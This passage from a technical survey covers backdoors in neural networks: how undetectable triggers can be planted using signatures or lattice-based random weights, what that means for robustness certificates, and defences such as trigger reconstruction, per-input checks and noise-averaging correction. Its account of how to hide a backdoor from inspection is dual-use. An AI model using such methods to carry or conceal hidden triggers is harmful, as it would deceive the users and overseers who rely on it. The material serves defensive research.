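A triggered input differs from the original in at most n + 1 features, so F_s contains it once s reaches n + 1. The trigger is dynamic because each message needs its own signature. For a simpler version of the scheme, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest n = 2,048, which would require s = 2,049, about two thirds of the features in a CIFAR-10 image.

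The change can still be tiny in L2 distance. If the attacker hides each bit in the last binary digit of a colour value, 2,049 changes have a total size of at most 0.18, well below the limit of 0.95 in the CBD example. But a single wrong bit makes the signature invalid, so noise would destroy the trigger. Adding noise to clean images would reveal a trigger that satisfied CBD's inequality. An undetectable trigger must therefore be large or fragile. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can help such a trigger survive noise much smaller than the trigger itself.

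A second construction withstands inspection of every weight. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and changes only how the random weights are drawn. Distinguishing these weights from normally drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

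The attacker activates this backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input. The vector changes about d^ε of the d features, and the attacker can choose a small ε, so F_s contains the trigger at a fairly small s. Anyone who sees one clean input and its triggered version can work out the vector and reuse it, which isn't possible with signatures.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the secret can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor, so the secret gives its owner no real advantage. In their own construction, for deep networks with a fixed random first layer, no test can reliably distinguish networks with the backdoor from those without it, even with unlimited computing power. But the backdoor does the reverse of an ordinary trigger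 by making a large change to the input that barely affects the output.

Another extension covers arbitrary networks but relies on a way of scrambling programs that, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, remains impractical.

### What undetectable backdoors mean for certificates

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training algorithm always produces networks that resist every small change to the input. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that algorithm, an attacker can produce a network with a working trigger for every input, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one.

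This limits how often a method can issue certificates for F_s, but it doesn't invalidate existing ones. A sound method can never certify the backdoored network if s is large enough to cover its trigger. If the method is also efficient, it can't often certify networks honestly trained with the same algorithm, because that would distinguish them from the backdoored network, which is impossible when the backdoor is undetectable even given the weights. It must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honestly trained networks too.

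The limit applies only where such a backdoor exists and only to sets that contain its trigger. It doesn't apply in the same way to the signature construction, because a method that reads the weights might succeed on honestly trained networks and fail on a network with the signature check.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labels can't achieve this kind of secrecy, because the defender can learn any trigger rule the attacker can plant this way. If training on labelled examples teaches a network which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the attacker's network reacts wrongly to at most 5% of triggered inputs and at most 5% of clean ones, the defender's copy of the rule has an error rate of at most 5%.

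Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret turned the rule into a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get before an attack.

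### Checking one input at a time

A defender may be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives, even if nobody can tell that the model has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a function, then receives a random input as the trigger. They must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing its answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

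The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases look identical. When it is random, a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the allowed functions can assign every possible combination of labels.

To check a new input, the defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function and uses the sample to predict the new input's label. The backdoor affects few inputs, so the sample probably contains none of them, and the prediction then reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the new input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's label for it.

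Defenders have limited computing power, so they need efficient defences. Christiano and colleagues prove that one exists for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions about obfuscated programs, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every network an attacker might build, though one might work for networks that come from ordinary training.

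### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also treat every model as if it had a backdoor, without trying to detect one. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging the model's output over noisy copies of the input. This makes the output nearly constant under small changes to the input, whoever trained the model. It also preserves accuracy on average if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. But the defender must guess the size of the trigger, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger too large for it. Adding enough noise to stop a large trigger may make the model useless.

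Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker who targets one particular input can corrupt the model's answers all around it, so the model gives the same wrong answer for every noisy copy. Their methods instead query the model at random points across the whole input space. The attacker can't corrupt the answers at many of those points without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

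For example, suppose the correct answer is roughly a linear function of the input. To estimate the answer at an input x*, the defender draws two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, queries the model at both, and uses the line through the two answers to calculate a value at x*. They repeat this many times and take the median estimate. Each point, taken alone, is an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on average is probably right about both, whatever the attacker did at x*.

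The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, and the defender needs no labelled examples for the correction itself. But extending the line magnifies errors. For an input with 784 features, the theorem guarantees an answer within 0.1 of the correct one only if the model is accurate to within about 0.000006 on most inputs. A second version magnifies errors less if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

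The same paper gives methods for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. For the trees, the defender can recover an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

These proofs require the suspect model only to have good average accuracy, which the defender can check on a random sample. They also require the correct answers to follow a known kind of simple function and the inputs to follow a known distribution. Nobody has such a description for photographs, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that there is almost no formal account of how image datasets are distributed.
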